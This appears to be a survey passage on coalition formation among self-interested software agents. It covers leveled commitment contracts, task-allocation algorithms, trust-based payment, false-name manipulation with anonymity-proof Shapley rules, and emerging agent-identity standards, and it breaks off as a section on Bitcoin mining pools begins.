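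Instead of setting a penalty for leaving, a contract could list what should happen in every possible future. Sandholm and Lesser point out that such a list soon becomes unmanageable, because events can matter in combination. Sometimes only one party can observe an event, and that party may lie about it. With a penalty, no one has to check the reasons for leaving.

Such contracts would help TRACONET's dispatch centres with the problem of pending bids. A centre could bid for a delivery on a rough estimate, before it knew whether its other bids would fill the truck. If they did, it could pay the penalty and hand the delivery back. Only the winning bidder would need to do the detailed planning.

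### Waiting for the other to go first

The agent with the outside offer of 15 may still stay, because if its partner leaves first, it is free to take the 15 and also collects the partner's penalty. If that penalty is 3, the agent receives 18 instead of 12.

Suppose both parties must announce their decisions at the same moment, and that each pays its penalty if both leave. Let p be the probability that the partner leaves, V the value of the contract, O the value of the outside offer, c the agent's own penalty and d the partner's. Leaving is better if

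$$O-c+pd\ >\ p(O+d)+(1-p)V,\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad O>V+\frac{c}{1-p}$$

The left side of the first inequality is the value of leaving, where the agent pays its own penalty and may collect the partner's. The right side is the value of staying, where the agent takes the outside offer only if the partner has released it. In the example, leaving is better only if p is below 40 per cent. If p is 50 per cent, leaving is worth 13.5 on average and staying is worth 14.

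If the agent has to announce its decision first, the limit drops to 25 per cent, because by leaving it gives up any chance of collecting the partner's penalty. The party that announces second has no reason to wait. If the first has left, the second stays and collects the penalty, and if the first has stayed, the second compares 12 with 10.

Waiting can hurt both parties. If both have an outside offer of 15 and both stay, each gets 10. If one had left, it would have received 12 and the other 18.

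Sandholm and Lesser show that such contracts can still be worth signing. In their example, a contractor wants a job done and a contractee could do it. The contractor will later find someone else to do the job at a price between 0 and 100, with every price equally likely, so it expects to pay 50 if it signs nothing. The contractee will later get another offer between 0 and 110, and expects it to be 55 on average. No binding contract suits both, because the contractee wants at least 55 and the contractor will pay at most 50.

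Suppose the contractor and contractee sign at a price of 52.50, with a penalty for leaving of 26.25 for the contractor and 30 for the contractee. If neither party tried to wait for the other to leave, the contractor would leave whenever it found an outside price below 26.25, and the contractee whenever it got an offer above 82.50. Because each party collects a penalty if the other leaves, both have a reason to wait, and the limits move to 20.50 and 90.24. A contractor that finds someone to do the job for 23 would save 3.25 by leaving, but it stays because there is an 18 per cent chance that the contractee will leave and pay it 30. Even so, the contractor pays 44.94 on average, compared with 50 without a contract, and the contractee receives 59.81 instead of 55.

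They also prove a more general result for cases where a binding contract is possible. Their proof uses a contract that only one party will ever leave, so neither has a reason to wait for the other to leave first. Suppose the binding price is 60, and the contractee could earn 45 elsewhere on average. The new contract raises the price to 61, sets the contractor's penalty for leaving at 16, and makes the contractee's penalty so high that it never leaves. The contractee gets 61 if the contractor stays and an average of 45 + 16 = 61 if the contractor leaves, so it gains 1 either way. The contractor leaves only when it can get the job done for less than 45. If there is any chance of this, the increase of 1 can be made small enough for the contractor to gain on average too.

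A leveled contract need never be worse than a binding one, since very high penalties make it binding in practice. But high penalties also make parties keep contracts that both would be better off ending. *Revenue Equivalence of Leveled Commitment Contracts* (Sandholm and Zhou, 1999) shows that different rules for leaving, including different orders in which the parties announce their decisions, give the same expected total gain if the parties choose the best price and penalties for each rule. This holds only for agents that care about the average outcome and not about risk.

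### Commitment among strangers

Both approaches have problems in an open system. When a GRATE* agent agrees to join a group, it also implicitly accepts the duty to keep the others informed, because every agent understands joint action the same way. An agent built by an outsider might agree to join but understand joint action differently. Jennings also notes that his way of choosing members depends on knowing what each agent can do, which is harder when agents often join and leave.

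Good faith is part of the definition of a joint persistent goal. If one agent suspects the other's intentions, the two have no mutual belief and therefore no joint commitment, even if the other agent thinks they have one. Levesque and colleagues accept this and say their theory offers no way to recognise deception. They compare the problem to international treaties, which usually depend on some means of verification.

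The duty to inform could help a dishonest agent. An agent with an outside offer of 15 could announce that the joint goal has become impossible and leave without paying anything. Unless the others can check this claim, they have to believe it or break the trust on which the commitment depends. The lie would gain the agent nothing under a leveled contract, because it would owe the penalty whatever its reason for leaving.

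Someone has to collect that penalty, though. The operator of an electronic marketplace could take deposits from both parties, and in experiments with learning agents, the software that runs the game can enforce their contracts. Without an enforcer, an agent can leave, keep the 3 and disappear without paying.

Even the announcements are hard to organise without a trusted third party. Each agent would like to speak last, because if the other has left, the last speaker can claim that it meant to stay and demand the penalty. Sandholm and Lesser suggest that the agents exchange their decisions in encrypted form and send the keys only after both messages have arrived. This stops an agent from changing its decision after seeing the other's, but it does not force an agent to send its key or pay the penalty.

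Strangers also know little about each other's prospects, but the calculations above assume that each party knows how likely the other is to get outside offers. An agent that overestimates the chance that its partner will leave waits too often instead of leaving, so the partner misses penalties it could have expected to collect. Sandholm and Lesser show that an agent's mistaken beliefs can hurt only the agent itself when just one party's prospects are uncertain, but can also hurt the partner when both parties' prospects are uncertain.

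Penalties for leaving, if they are collected, can hold together a coalition that no division of the gains could make stable. The three purchasing agents, for example, had 88 dollars to share and an empty core. Suppose they have agreed on shares of 45, 30 and 13, and that any agent that leaves must pay 3 dollars to whoever stays behind. A and B together receive 75. As a pair they would save 80, but they would owe C 6 and keep only 74, so they stay. The other two pairs would lose even more by leaving. If C cannot make A and B pay, they gain 5 dollars by leaving and C gets nothing.

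## Task groups on the internet: members and jobs that come and go

GRATE*'s diagnosis agent chose its partners from two colleagues it already knew. On the internet, the skills for a task may be spread across dozens of agents with different owners, and the tasks and agents can change while groups are forming. The earliest methods were designed to quickly match a fixed set of agents to a fixed list of tasks.

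### One coalition at a time

*Methods for task allocation via agent coalition formation* (Shehory and Kraus, 1998) describes the best-known of these methods. Each agent has certain amounts of various capabilities, and a coalition can do a task if its members together have the amounts the task requires. The agents all aim to maximize the system's total benefit, so none has to be paid to join. In the basic version, each agent belongs to only one coalition.

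The designer first sets a maximum coalition size k. Twenty agents can form about a million coalitions, but only 1,350 of these have three members or fewer. For a fixed k, the number of permitted coalitions grows roughly as n^k, where n is the number of agents. With k = 3, forty agents can form 10,700.

The agents then divide the work of valuing these coalitions. Each agent lists the permitted coalitions it could belong to. It contacts another agent and promises to value some of the coalitions that contain them both, and the other agent crosses those off its list. They continue until the lists are empty. With an even split, each of twenty agents values about 68 coalitions. For each coalition, the agent goes through the tasks the members could do and keeps the best one.

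Finally, the agents choose coalitions in rounds. Each agent announces the coalition with the lowest cost per member among those it has valued, and they all adopt the lowest of those announced. They then remove its members and task from consideration, revalue any remaining coalition whose value depended on that task, and begin the next round. If time runs out, the coalitions formed so far can go ahead with their tasks.

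In an invented example with k = 2, agents P, Q, R and S have two tasks. A report needs 4 hours of translation and 2 of analysis, and a survey needs 2 of translation and 4 of analysis. P can supply 3 hours of translation and 1 of analysis, Q can supply 1 and 3, and R and S can each supply 2 and 2. No agent can do either task alone. The pairs would have these costs in dollars:

| Pair | Report | Survey |
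|---|---|---|
| P and Q | 30 | 20 |
| P and R | 28 | not able |
| P and S | 32 | not able |
| Q and R | not able | 30 |
| Q and S | not able | 26 |
| R and S | 60 | 45 |

In the first round, P and Q win the survey at 20 dollars. Only R and S are left for the second round. Their best task was the survey at 45 dollars, but it is already taken, so they take the report at 60. The total is 80 dollars, the most expensive of the four ways to get both tasks done. The cheapest gives the report to P and R and the survey to Q and S, for 54 dollars.

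It could have been much worse. If R and S had needed 1,000 dollars for the report, the agents would still have chosen P and Q first and ended up paying 1,020. A guarantee is possible only if the members left over from a good coalition can still do something useful for no more than the whole coalition would have cost. In that case,

$$\text{total cost}\ \le\ \Bigl(1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1k\Bigr)\times\text{lowest total cost with coalitions of at most }k$$

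Suppose a coalition in the cheapest arrangement has m agents and costs c, and each agent is assigned an equal share of the cost of the coalition the method puts it in. When the method places the first of the m agents, the whole coalition is still available at c/m each, so that agent's share is at most c/m. When it places the next one, the other m − 1 could still work together for c or less, so the share is at most c/(m − 1). Continuing this way, the shares add up to at most c(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m), which is 1.5 times c for pairs and about 1.8 times c for groups of three. Shehory and Kraus prove a bound of this kind, based on earlier work on covering a set with the cheapest collection of smaller sets. The bound does not cover what the agents lose through the size limit itself, so Sandholm and colleagues could still say that the result may be arbitrarily far from the best coalition structure.

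The method is fast. The work each agent does to value possible groups grows roughly as n^(k−1) times the number of tasks, where n is the number of agents and k is the maximum group size. With groups of up to three, doubling the number of agents roughly quadruples that work.

### When the list changes

Suppose P goes offline halfway through the survey. Q cannot finish it alone, and R and S are busy with the report. Meanwhile, a new agent arrives that could do the report with R for 10 dollars. If the agents start over, R and S lose their work. If they only replace P, they keep an arrangement that nobody would choose now.

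The values also go out of date. When a twenty-first agent joins twenty others, it adds 211 coalitions of up to three members, and a new task has to be checked against every coalition. If some agents learn of a change later than others, they may compare different lists and choose different coalitions.

Shehory and Kraus discuss how to use their method in an open system. Shehory, Sycara and Jha (1997), in *Multi-agent Coordination through Coalition Formation*, used coalition algorithms in a working system that gathered and filtered information on the web, though they had to relax some of the theory's assumptions. Lerman and Shehory (2000), in *Coalition Formation for Large-Scale Electronic Markets*, let groups form without planning. Their agents move around at random, join when they meet and leave with some probability, and a set of equations predicts how many coalitions of each size there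 will be over time. The operator of a large market could use these predictions, but they don't help an agent find a partner with a particular skill by a deadline.

### DCF-S: rehearse, then negotiate

Klusch and Gerber (2002), in *Dynamic Coalition Formation among Rational Agents*, doubt that computing a Shapley value makes sense in a system that changes frequently. They propose a scheme, DCF-S, for self-interested agents that come and go freely and can receive new goals at any time. Each coalition has a leading agent that keeps looking for a better set of members, negotiates on the coalition's behalf, and pays the members their shares.

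Asking everyone about every possible change would take too many messages, so the leader first simulates changes on its own. It picks candidates whose known capabilities match the goal. Then, starting from the current coalition, it makes a fixed number of random moves, each time adding a candidate, dropping a member or doing nothing. It may add a candidate only if the estimated risk of working with it is low enough, and drop a member only if the risk of keeping it is too high. Each dropped member adds to a running penalty, because the leader would be breaking an agreement.

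The leader starts to negotiate only if the simulated coalition is worth much more than the present one, the penalties stay below a ceiling, and nothing relevant has changed in the meantime. *Issues of Dynamic Coalition Formation Among Rational Agents*, an earlier sketch of the scheme, explains that the large difference in value is meant to prevent constant reshuffling. The designer has to decide how large it must be.

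Suppose leader A has a coalition with B and C worth 100 dollars, and rates B's risk at 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. Replacing B with D, whose risk is 0.2, would raise the value to 130. If A accepts newcomers with a risk of up to 0.4 and drops members with a risk above 0.5, it can add D and dismiss B. Dismissing B would cost A a penalty of 10, which is under its ceiling of 15. If A considers a gain of 30 large enough, it makes D an offer.

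If a member leaves or a negotiation fails, the leader stops the other negotiations for that goal and simulates again. It keeps the agents that have already agreed, since dropping them would damage its reputation and leave it owing them penalties. This partial restart is the scheme's main way of handling P going offline.

The design has some gaps. In the published pseudocode, the leader carries out all the changes at the same time, so A could dismiss B and pay the 10 dollars before D has agreed. The earlier sketch proposed leveled commitment contracts for this stage because some of the negotiations may fail. The leader also checks the penalties against a ceiling rather than against the gain, so if the standard for "much more" is low enough, it could pay 12 dollars in penalties for an improvement of 10.

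The payment rule is another weak point. Klusch and Gerber suggest a two-party form of the Shapley value, in which each side gets what it could earn separately plus half of the gain from joining. This is quick to compute and works as long as joining produces a gain. But they say that algorithms based on this rule don't suit changing environments, where a merger can lose money. Gerber and Klusch (2003) call for a version adapted to such cases in *DCF-S*, but don't specify one.

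The 2002 article describes implementation and experiments as continuing work, and the 2003 version reports none either, so these papers do not show how well DCF-S works. The 2003 version does compare the design with one rival scheme, in which an agent hastily assembles a group from neighbours it knows. Members of that group cannot leave voluntarily, and the agent does not improve the group later. Gerber and Klusch concede that neither scheme guarantees the best coalition, and that changes may come too fast for a leader to carry out any of its simulated plans.

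In *Integrating Self-organisation into Dynamic Coalition Formation*, Ye, Zhang and Sutanto (2012) let agents partly leave a coalition. Agents can talk only to their neighbours, and each can belong to several coalitions, with a different level of involvement in each. An agent can cancel a provisional agreement without penalty. It cannot cancel a final agreement, but it can pay a penalty to reduce its involvement and give the time to another coalition. This paper is also an outline without experiments.

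### ACCORD: coalitions that bid against each other

Agents in an open market may also ask for more than a task costs them, or hold out for the best-paid part of it. Scully and Madden (2016) tried to make both strategies unprofitable with an auction protocol called ACCORD, which they tested in *Promoting Cooperation and Fairness in Self-interested Multi-Agent Systems*.

In ACCORD, a customer gives an auctioneer a task with several subtasks. Agents reply with the subtasks they can do, and the auctioneer sends everybody the combined list. Any agent can then propose a coalition to others, stating who would do what and for how much. If all of them accept, the proposer submits the coalition to the auction as a sealed bid, and the coalition with the lowest total price gets the task. In the public version, agents must reveal their price for each subtask at the start. In the private version, they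 reveal only which subtasks they can do, and the others have to learn their prices from experience.

An agent can submit only one bid of its own, but it can accept any number of proposals from others. It has a reason to accept them, because each acceptance is another chance of being in the winning coalition. Asking for too much hurts its chances, because its own bids become more expensive and others become less likely to invite it.

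Scully and Madden simulated 20 agents competing for 50 tasks in a row, and repeated this with 10 sets of random data. Each task had 8 subtasks out of 20 possible kinds, and each agent could do 8 kinds. The average price of a subtask was between 10 and 99 units, with small differences between agents. Agents were either fair or selfish and either cooperative or uncooperative, with five agents in each of the four combinations. Selfish agents added between 1 and 4 units to their true price. Uncooperative agents turned down any subtask that paid less than a certain fraction of their best-paid one. If that fraction was 0.5, an agent that could earn 40 units for one subtask would refuse another that paid 15, even if 15 was its full price.

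The fair and cooperative agents earned the most by the end in both versions, and agents generally earned less the more selfish or uncooperative they were. Both kinds of behaviour reduced earnings more in the public version. In the private version, results were unstable at first while agents learned about each other, and mildly uncooperative agents briefly earned more than the cooperative ones. Such agents are hard to spot because they refuse only some of the time, whereas a selfish agent overcharges on every subtask.

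The market in these tests was very competitive. With 20 agents that each do 8 of 20 kinds of subtask, about eight agents can do each kind. Their prices for it vary with a standard deviation of only 2 units, so adding 4 units makes an agent more expensive than most of its rivals. An agent with a rare skill could probably overcharge and still be invited. Also, half the agents in each run were selfish by design and never changed their behaviour, so the results show that fair agents did better in this mixture, but not that an agent free to choose its markup would choose zero.

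No agent in ACCORD is paid without doing the work, because the tests measure the reward from winning auctions. The protocol does not cover members that leave after their coalition has won.

### Trusting a partner's costs and promises

An agent that chooses partners by price alone will prefer a cheap one that often fails. *Trusted Kernel-Based Coalition Formation* (2005), by Blankenburg, Dash and colleagues, brings each agent's reliability into the value of a coalition. In an invented example, agent L needs one partner for a job worth 100 dollars if it succeeds. P reports a cost of 30 and has completed 60 per cent of its past jobs. Q reports a cost of 40 and has completed 90 per cent. If q is the chance of success and c the partner's cost, which L has to cover in any case, the expected gain is

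$$100q-c$$

This is 30 dollars with P and 50 with Q, so L should choose Q, although P would be better by 10 dollars if both were certain to finish.

Blankenburg and colleagues divide the gain by a rule called the kernel, which compares partners two at a time and balances what each could get without the other. L could get up to 30 dollars by working with P, which has no other offers, and Q would get nothing without L. The kernel gives L 40 of the 50 dollars and Q 10, so each gets 10 dollars more than it could without the other. An agent's reliability affects its pay as well as its chance of being chosen. If Q had completed only 80 per cent of its jobs, the expected gain would be 40 dollars and Q would get 5.

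Like TRACONET's equal split, the rule gives Q a reason to overstate its cost. If Q reports 45 dollars instead of 40, its share of the gain falls to 7.50 dollars, but L also pays Q 5 dollars for a cost it does not have. Q can keep raising its reported cost until it reaches 60 dollars, where P becomes just as attractive to L.

To remove this temptation, Blankenburg and colleagues combine a payment scheme with encrypted communication. In their simulations, agents played repeatedly while a trust model updated each agent's estimated reliability. In the long run, the method always chose the coalition structure with the highest expected value, and agents' payments matched their reliability.

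In an open system, many partners will not stay for long, and newcomers have no record. DCF-S therefore adds "world-utility agents", which collect ratings from everyone and pass them on to any agent that asks. The 2002 sketch acknowledges that a group of agents could manipulate the ratings for its own benefit. It stores only each agent's latest rating and uses the median, so a few extreme ratings have little effect. The later versions assume that the records are safe from tampering, but someone could still submit a false rating, and an owner that can pose as many agents could submit enough of them to move the median.

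### What agents can use today

*Dynamic Service Matchmaking Among Agents in Open Information Environments* distinguished agents that provide services, agents that request them, and middle agents that help the two find each other on an internet where either may disappear without notice. The Agent2Agent protocol, which Google published in April 2025 and soon handed to the Linux Foundation, now covers part of this work. An agent publishes a "card", a small file that lists its skills, its address and how to log in. Other agents can look for the card at a standard place on the owner's website or in a catalogue. The owner can sign the card digitally, which shows who issued it but not how well the agent performs the services it offers.

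When one agent gives another a task under this protocol, the task gets an identifier and a status, such as working, completed, failed or cancelled. The two agents can attach messages and results to it. In terms of joint commitment, this gives the agent doing the work a standard way to report that the task is finished or has failed. The protocol does not require that agent to be honest, or the agent that assigned the task to explain why it no longer matters.

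This is also a record between two parties, a client and a contractor. P, Q and R could use it to pass work to each other, but it has no standard form for a three-way agreement on shares and no penalty for leaving. They would have to write these terms themselves and find someone to enforce them.

Payment protocols record promises that are more binding. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, from September 2025, uses signed "mandates" to prove what a person has authorised an agent to buy. In a dispute, the seller can show the mandate to help settle who approved the purchase, but a coalition also needs a record of who did which part of the work and what each member is owed.

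ERC-8004, a 2025 proposal for the Ethereum blockchain, would help establish agents' reliability through public registries of their identities, client feedback and independent checks on their work. These registries are similar to the world-utility agents of DCF-S, but use a shared ledger instead of trusted record-keepers. ERC-8004 warns that someone could create fake agents to inflate a reputation.

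## Anonymous members: gaining by posing as several agents

A job pays 90 dollars and needs three skills, a, b and c. Agent X has skill a, and agent Y has b and c. Neither can do the job alone, so the Shapley value gives each of them 45 dollars. Suppose Y now registers under two names, one with skill b and one with skill c. The system's operator sees three agents, all needed for the job, and pays each 30 dollars, so Y collects 60 dollars for the same work.

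In false-name manipulation, one agent poses as several to get a larger share or more power. Yokoo, Conitzer and colleagues (2005), in *Coalitional Games in Open Anonymous Environments*, considered it virtually impossible to detect on the internet and looked for payment rules that make it pointless.

An agent can earn more by using more names. If a job needs all of n agents and one of them poses as k agents, the Shapley value multiplies its payment by nk/(n + k − 1), according to Burnat and Davidson (2026) in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*. With two agents, one of them using ten false names, that agent would receive 82 dollars out of 90. Y has only two skills to divide among its names, but the sellers of AI training data that Burnat and Davidson study can divide their data into as many pieces as they like. The other agents have the same incentive to split,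 and if they all did, their payments would be equal again, as Aziz and Paterson (2009) note in *False name manipulations in weighted voting games*.

### Why the usual rules fail

The operator cannot solve this with a better formula as long as it sees only names. Suppose a rule pays out the whole 90 dollars and pays equal contributors equally. Any such rule gives two indispensable agents 45 each and three indispensable agents 30 each, so Y can raise its total from 45 to 60 by using two names. Yokoo and colleagues use this argument to prove that no rule can pay out everything, treat equal contributors equally and be safe from false names.

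The core is no help either. Nobody can earn anything without the others, so every division of the 90 dollars is in the core, both with two names and with three. The operator still has to pick one, and a standard way of picking, the least core, leads back to 45 each and 30 each. (It chooses the divisions under which even the least satisfied subgroup is as far as possible from gaining by leaving.)

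Agents can also gain by posing as fewer than they are. Suppose another job worth 90 dollars needs skill a and either b or c, and three agents each have a different one of these skills. The Shapley value gives 60 dollars to the agent with a and 15 to each of the others. If those two pose as a single agent, they become indispensable and together get 45 dollars instead of 30. In the core, they would get nothing as separate agents, because the agent with a needs only one of them and can always switch to the other.

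### Paying for skills instead of names

Yokoo and colleagues therefore define the characteristic function over skills. The operator must know which skills agents might have and what each set of skills can earn. Agents declare their skills and cannot claim one they lack, because the lie would be discovered when the work starts. Each skill is also unique in this model, so Y cannot declare b under two names.

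The operator can now calculate a Shapley value for each skill and pay every agent the total for the skills it declares. In the job that needs all three skills, each earns 30 dollars. Y gets 60 dollars whether it uses one name or two, so it no longer has to lie to get the larger amount. Mergers don't change the total paid either, since the payment for a skill does not depend on who declares it.

But Y can now gain by hiding a skill. In the job that needs a and either b or c, skills b and c earn 15 dollars each, so Y gets 30 dollars. If Y hides c, the operator sees only a and b, needs both, and pays 45 dollars for each, so Y earns 15 dollars more.

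### The anonymity-proof core

The anonymity-proof core removes this temptation as well. It consists of payment rules that cover every set of skills agents might declare. Let π(s, S) be the payment for skill s when the agents together declare the set S, and let v(S) be what S can earn. A rule is in the anonymity-proof core if it meets three conditions:

1. It pays out everything: the payments π(s, S) add up to v(S), for every S.
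2. No group of skills could earn more by leaving: for every S′ inside S, the payments π(s, S) for the skills in S′ add up to at least v(S′).
3. Hiding never pays. If an agent has the skills H and the others declare R, then for every smaller set H′ inside H,

$$\sum_{s\in H'}\pi(s,H'\cup R)\ \le\ \sum_{s\in H}\pi(s,H\cup R)$$

Yokoo and colleagues also prove the converse, that a rule must have this form if it ignores names, pays out everything, gives no group a reason to leave, and withstands hiding, false names and collusion.

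For the job that needs a and either b or c, the only such rule pays all 90 dollars for skill a. When agents declare all three skills, the payments for b and c must be zero to be in the core. When they declare only a and b, the payment for b must still be zero, because otherwise Y would hide c to be paid for b. Y earns nothing under this rule, so it has no reason to lie or to take part.

An anonymity-proof core can exist only if every set of skills has an ordinary core. With three skills this condition is enough, but with four it may not be. In an invented example, a job worth 90 dollars needs two matching skills. Skill a matches b and c, and b also matches d, so the four skills together are enough for two jobs. Every set of skills has a core here. If agents declare a, b and c, the core gives all 90 dollars to a, and if they declare a, b and d, it gives all 90 to b. Suppose they declare only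 a and b. Any payment for b would tempt an agent with b and c to hide c, and any payment for a would tempt an agent with a and d to hide d. The rule therefore can't pay either skill, but it has to pay out 90 dollars, so no anonymity-proof core exists in this example.

Convex games always have an anonymity-proof core. For games without one, Yokoo and colleagues relax the second condition just enough for a rule to exist. Some groups may then gain by leaving, but nobody gains by using false names, colluding or hiding skills.

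The main drawback is the amount of computation. A rule needs a payment for every skill in every possible set of skills, which makes n·2^(n−1) payments for n skills, or about 10 million for 20 skills and 16 billion for 30. To find them, the operator has to solve a linear optimisation problem of about that size. *A Compact Representation Scheme for Coalitional Games in Open Anonymous Environments* (Ohta, Iwasaki and colleagues, 2006) gives a shorter way to write such rules, but in the worst case their length still grows exponentially.

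### The anonymity-proof Shapley value

Ohta, Conitzer and colleagues (2008), in *Anonymity-proof Shapley Value*, proposed a much cheaper rule. The operator calculates the Shapley value sh(s, T) of each skill once, for the set T of all the skills that could turn up. It then divides whatever the declared skills earn in proportion to these values:

$$\pi(s,S)=v(S)\cdot\frac{\mathrm{sh}(s,T)}{\sum_{t\in S}\mathrm{sh}(t,T)}$$

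In the job that needs a and either b or c, the three values are 60, 15 and 15. Y gets 30 dollars if it declares both skills. If it hides c, it gets 15/75 of the 90 dollars, or 18. Hiding a skill never pays under this rule, because it cannot increase the total and it reduces the agent's proportion of it. The four rules would pay Y these amounts, in dollars:

| Payment rule | Y is honest | Y uses two names | Y hides c |
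|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value of each name | 45 | 30 | 45 |
| Shapley value of each skill | 30 | 30 | 45 |
| Anonymity-proof core | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anonymity-proof Shapley value | 30 | 30 | 18 |

The anonymity-proof Shapley value always exists, and the operator has to store only one number per skill. However, it can pay for a skill that adds nothing. Suppose a job worth 90 dollars needs skills a and b, or c and d, or any three of the four. If agents declare a, b and d, then d is superfluous, but all four skills have the same value in the full set, so d still gets 30 dollars. The agents with a and b would do better to leave and share the 90 dollars. Ohta and colleagues prove that every rule that pays out everything and withstands the hiding of skills must sometimes pay for a superfluous skill.

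They also compared their rule with the ordinary Shapley value of each skill in randomly generated games with 3 to 12 skills. On average, the two gave about a tenth of the money to different skills. Three other anonymity-proof rules, which paid skills in a fixed order of priority, differed more from the Shapley value.

Both anonymity-proof solutions assume that every skill is unique, but software is easy to copy. To handle copies, Burnat and Davidson group near-identical data and treat each group as one player. In their tests on artificial classification tasks, sellers that submitted copies or near-copies under false names got 1.74 times their honest payment under the Shapley value, and 0.96 times with grouping. Grouping does not detect a seller that puts different data under each name, as Y does with its skills, because nothing in the data connects the names. To detect such a seller, the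 operator needs evidence of who owns each account.

### Splitting votes

In a weighted voting game, each agent has a weight, such as its votes or the computing time it can contribute, and a coalition wins if its total weight reaches a quota. If winning is worth 1, an agent's Shapley value is the fraction of possible joining orders in which its arrival brings the total from below the quota to or above the quota. This value measures the agent's power, and an operator can also use it to divide a prize.

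Splitting can raise or lower this power. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues, 2011) gives an example with three agents of weight 2 and a quota of 6. A coalition needs all three agents to win, so each has a third of the power. If one agent splits into two names of weight 1, all four names are needed, so each name has a quarter of the power and the agent's total rises from 1/3 to 1/2.

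With a quota of 5, the same split reduces the agent's power from 1/3 to 1/6. The other two agents now need only one of its two names to reach the quota. Each name is therefore decisive only if it arrives third, after both other agents, which happens in 2 of the 24 possible orders.

Aziz and colleagues prove how far a split into two names can change an agent's power. If the agent has power φ among n agents, and its two names have φ′ and φ″, then

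$$\frac{2}{n+1}\,\varphi\ \le\ \varphi'+\varphi''\ \le\ \frac{2n}{n+1}\,\varphi$$

The lower bound comes from taking any order in which the original agent is decisive and putting the two names in its place, one directly after the other. One of the names is decisive whichever comes first, so each old order gives two new ones, while the total number of orders grows by a factor of n + 1. A similar count gives the upper bound, since each old order gives at most 2n new ones. With three agents, the bounds are half and one and a half times the original power, and the two examples reach them. With twenty agents, a split can nearly double an agent's power or cut it by 90 per cent.

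Using more names does not always help. If two agents have weight 5 and the quota is 6, an agent that splits into two names raises its power from 1/2 to 2/3. If it splits into five names of weight 1, its power drops to 1/6, because the other agent then needs only one of the five.

Whether an agent gains by splitting also depends on how power is measured. The Banzhaf index counts the coalitions that an agent turns from losing to winning, and divides this by the total for all agents. If the quota is 5 and the weights are 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1, the agent with weight 2 can split into two agents of weight 1. This lowers its Shapley value from 2/5 to 1/3 but raises its Banzhaf index from 5/17 to 1/3. *Pool Formation in Oceanic Games* (2025) finds, in a model of cryptocurrency pools, that sharing by Shapley value protects pools against members who spread their stake over several pools under different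 names, while sharing in proportion to stake does not.

An agent would have to work out in advance whether a split will help. Aziz and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves it quickly for every game. *False-Name Manipulation in Weighted Voting Games is Hard for Probabilistic Polynomial Time* (Rey and Rothe, 2013) shows that it is almost certainly harder than the usual NP problems, because it involves comparing numbers of solutions instead of finding one.

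In practice, this gives the operator little protection. Aziz and colleagues generated random games with 5 to 24 agents and an average weight of 200. A simple program tried every way of dividing an agent's weight between two names in whole numbers, and estimated the agent's power from a sample of joining orders. In more than 95.5 per cent of the games, it found a split that raised the agent's power. However, fewer than 40 per cent of possible splits did this, so an agent that split without calculating would probably lose power. The program also used every agent's weight, which agents in an open system may not know.

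### Making names expensive

An operator could keep the ordinary Shapley value and charge a fee for each name. In the job that needs all three skills, Y gains 15 dollars by using a second name, so a 16-dollar fee would make that unprofitable. But X would have to pay the fee too, and an honest agent that expected to earn 10 dollars would not join.

Names may also cost less than the operator thinks. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Amortization*, study systems that ask for something costly, such as a phone number, but let several accounts share it. If a number costs K and can verify m accounts, and each account costs a further c, then g accounts cost

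$$K\left\lceil \frac{g}{m}\right\rceil+g\,c\qquad\text{instead of}\qquad g\,(K+c)$$

The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. If a phone number costs 16 dollars, verifies up to five accounts and is the only expense, Y's second name is free. Using published prices for phone verification, Maleki and colleagues found that assuming one phone number per account overstates an attacker's costs by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3. They recommend limiting how many accounts can share a number, which raises the cost of false names without charging honest agents more. In 2023, the anonymity network Tor instead raised its limit on relays per network address from two to eight. In Maleki and colleagues' model, this made one kind of attack 8 to 72 per cent cheaper, depending on the price of an address relative to that of a relay.

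Instead of charging newcomers, a system can distrust them until they have built up a record. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) summarises work by Friedman and Resnick showing that this also puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage. An agent can also have its false names praise one another. The same review cites a proof by Cheng and Friedman that no reputation system that treats all participants symmetrically can withstand this. Some systems that start from particular trusted members can withstand it.

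### Checking who owns an agent

Creating another software agent costs almost nothing. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) therefore recommends registration costs for the agents' operators and limits on how fast new identities can appear. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had more than 1.5 million agents, but security researchers could trace them to only about 17,000 people, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). This does not prove manipulation, since owners may have good reasons to run many agents, but it does show that the number of agents is a poor guide to the number of independent parties.

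To share gains, an operator needs to know which agents have the same owner, and many forms of identification do not reveal this. OpenAI's agents adopted signed messages on a message board in July 2026, but a signature shows only which key signed a message, and one owner can have many keys. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), Andrew Shikiar of the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards, calls for cryptographic proof that a person has authorised an agent's purchases. But Y's owner could authorise both of Y's names.

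*Binding Agent ID* (2025) comes closer to what the operator needs. It links each agent to a user identity, and the user must prove cryptographically that someone has checked its legal identity. Y's two names should then lead back to the same owner, unless that owner sets up a second company. Such schemes are still at an early stage. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Web 4.0*, found that only 2 of 13 proposed Ethereum standards specifically for AI agents were final. Agent identity also came up repeatedly at a November 2026 meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet. After attending, Flanagan (2026) asked in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* why anyone wants to identify agents and what doing so means for the people they act for.

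These checks make a system less open. In 2002 John Douceur showed that, under realistic conditions, only a central authority that vouches for identities can prevent false names. With identities checked, the operator could go back to the ordinary Shapley value and treat each owner as one player. Y would get 45 dollars for the job that needs all three skills, however many names it used. It could not gain by hiding a skill either, because an owner with fewer skills never adds more to a coalition. Owners could still gain by merging. In the job that needs a and either b or c, the owners of b and c could found a joint company and collect 45 dollars instead of a combined 30. An identity check would not prevent this, because the company really exists.

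## Bitcoin mining pools: sharing rewards and cheating partners

Most Bitcoin mining pools let anyone join and know little about their members beyond a payment address. Members can't raise their pay by using false names, because a pool pays for computing work, and spreading the same computers over ten accounts doesn't increase the work done. But they can cheat by working only when the pay is best or by pretending to work.

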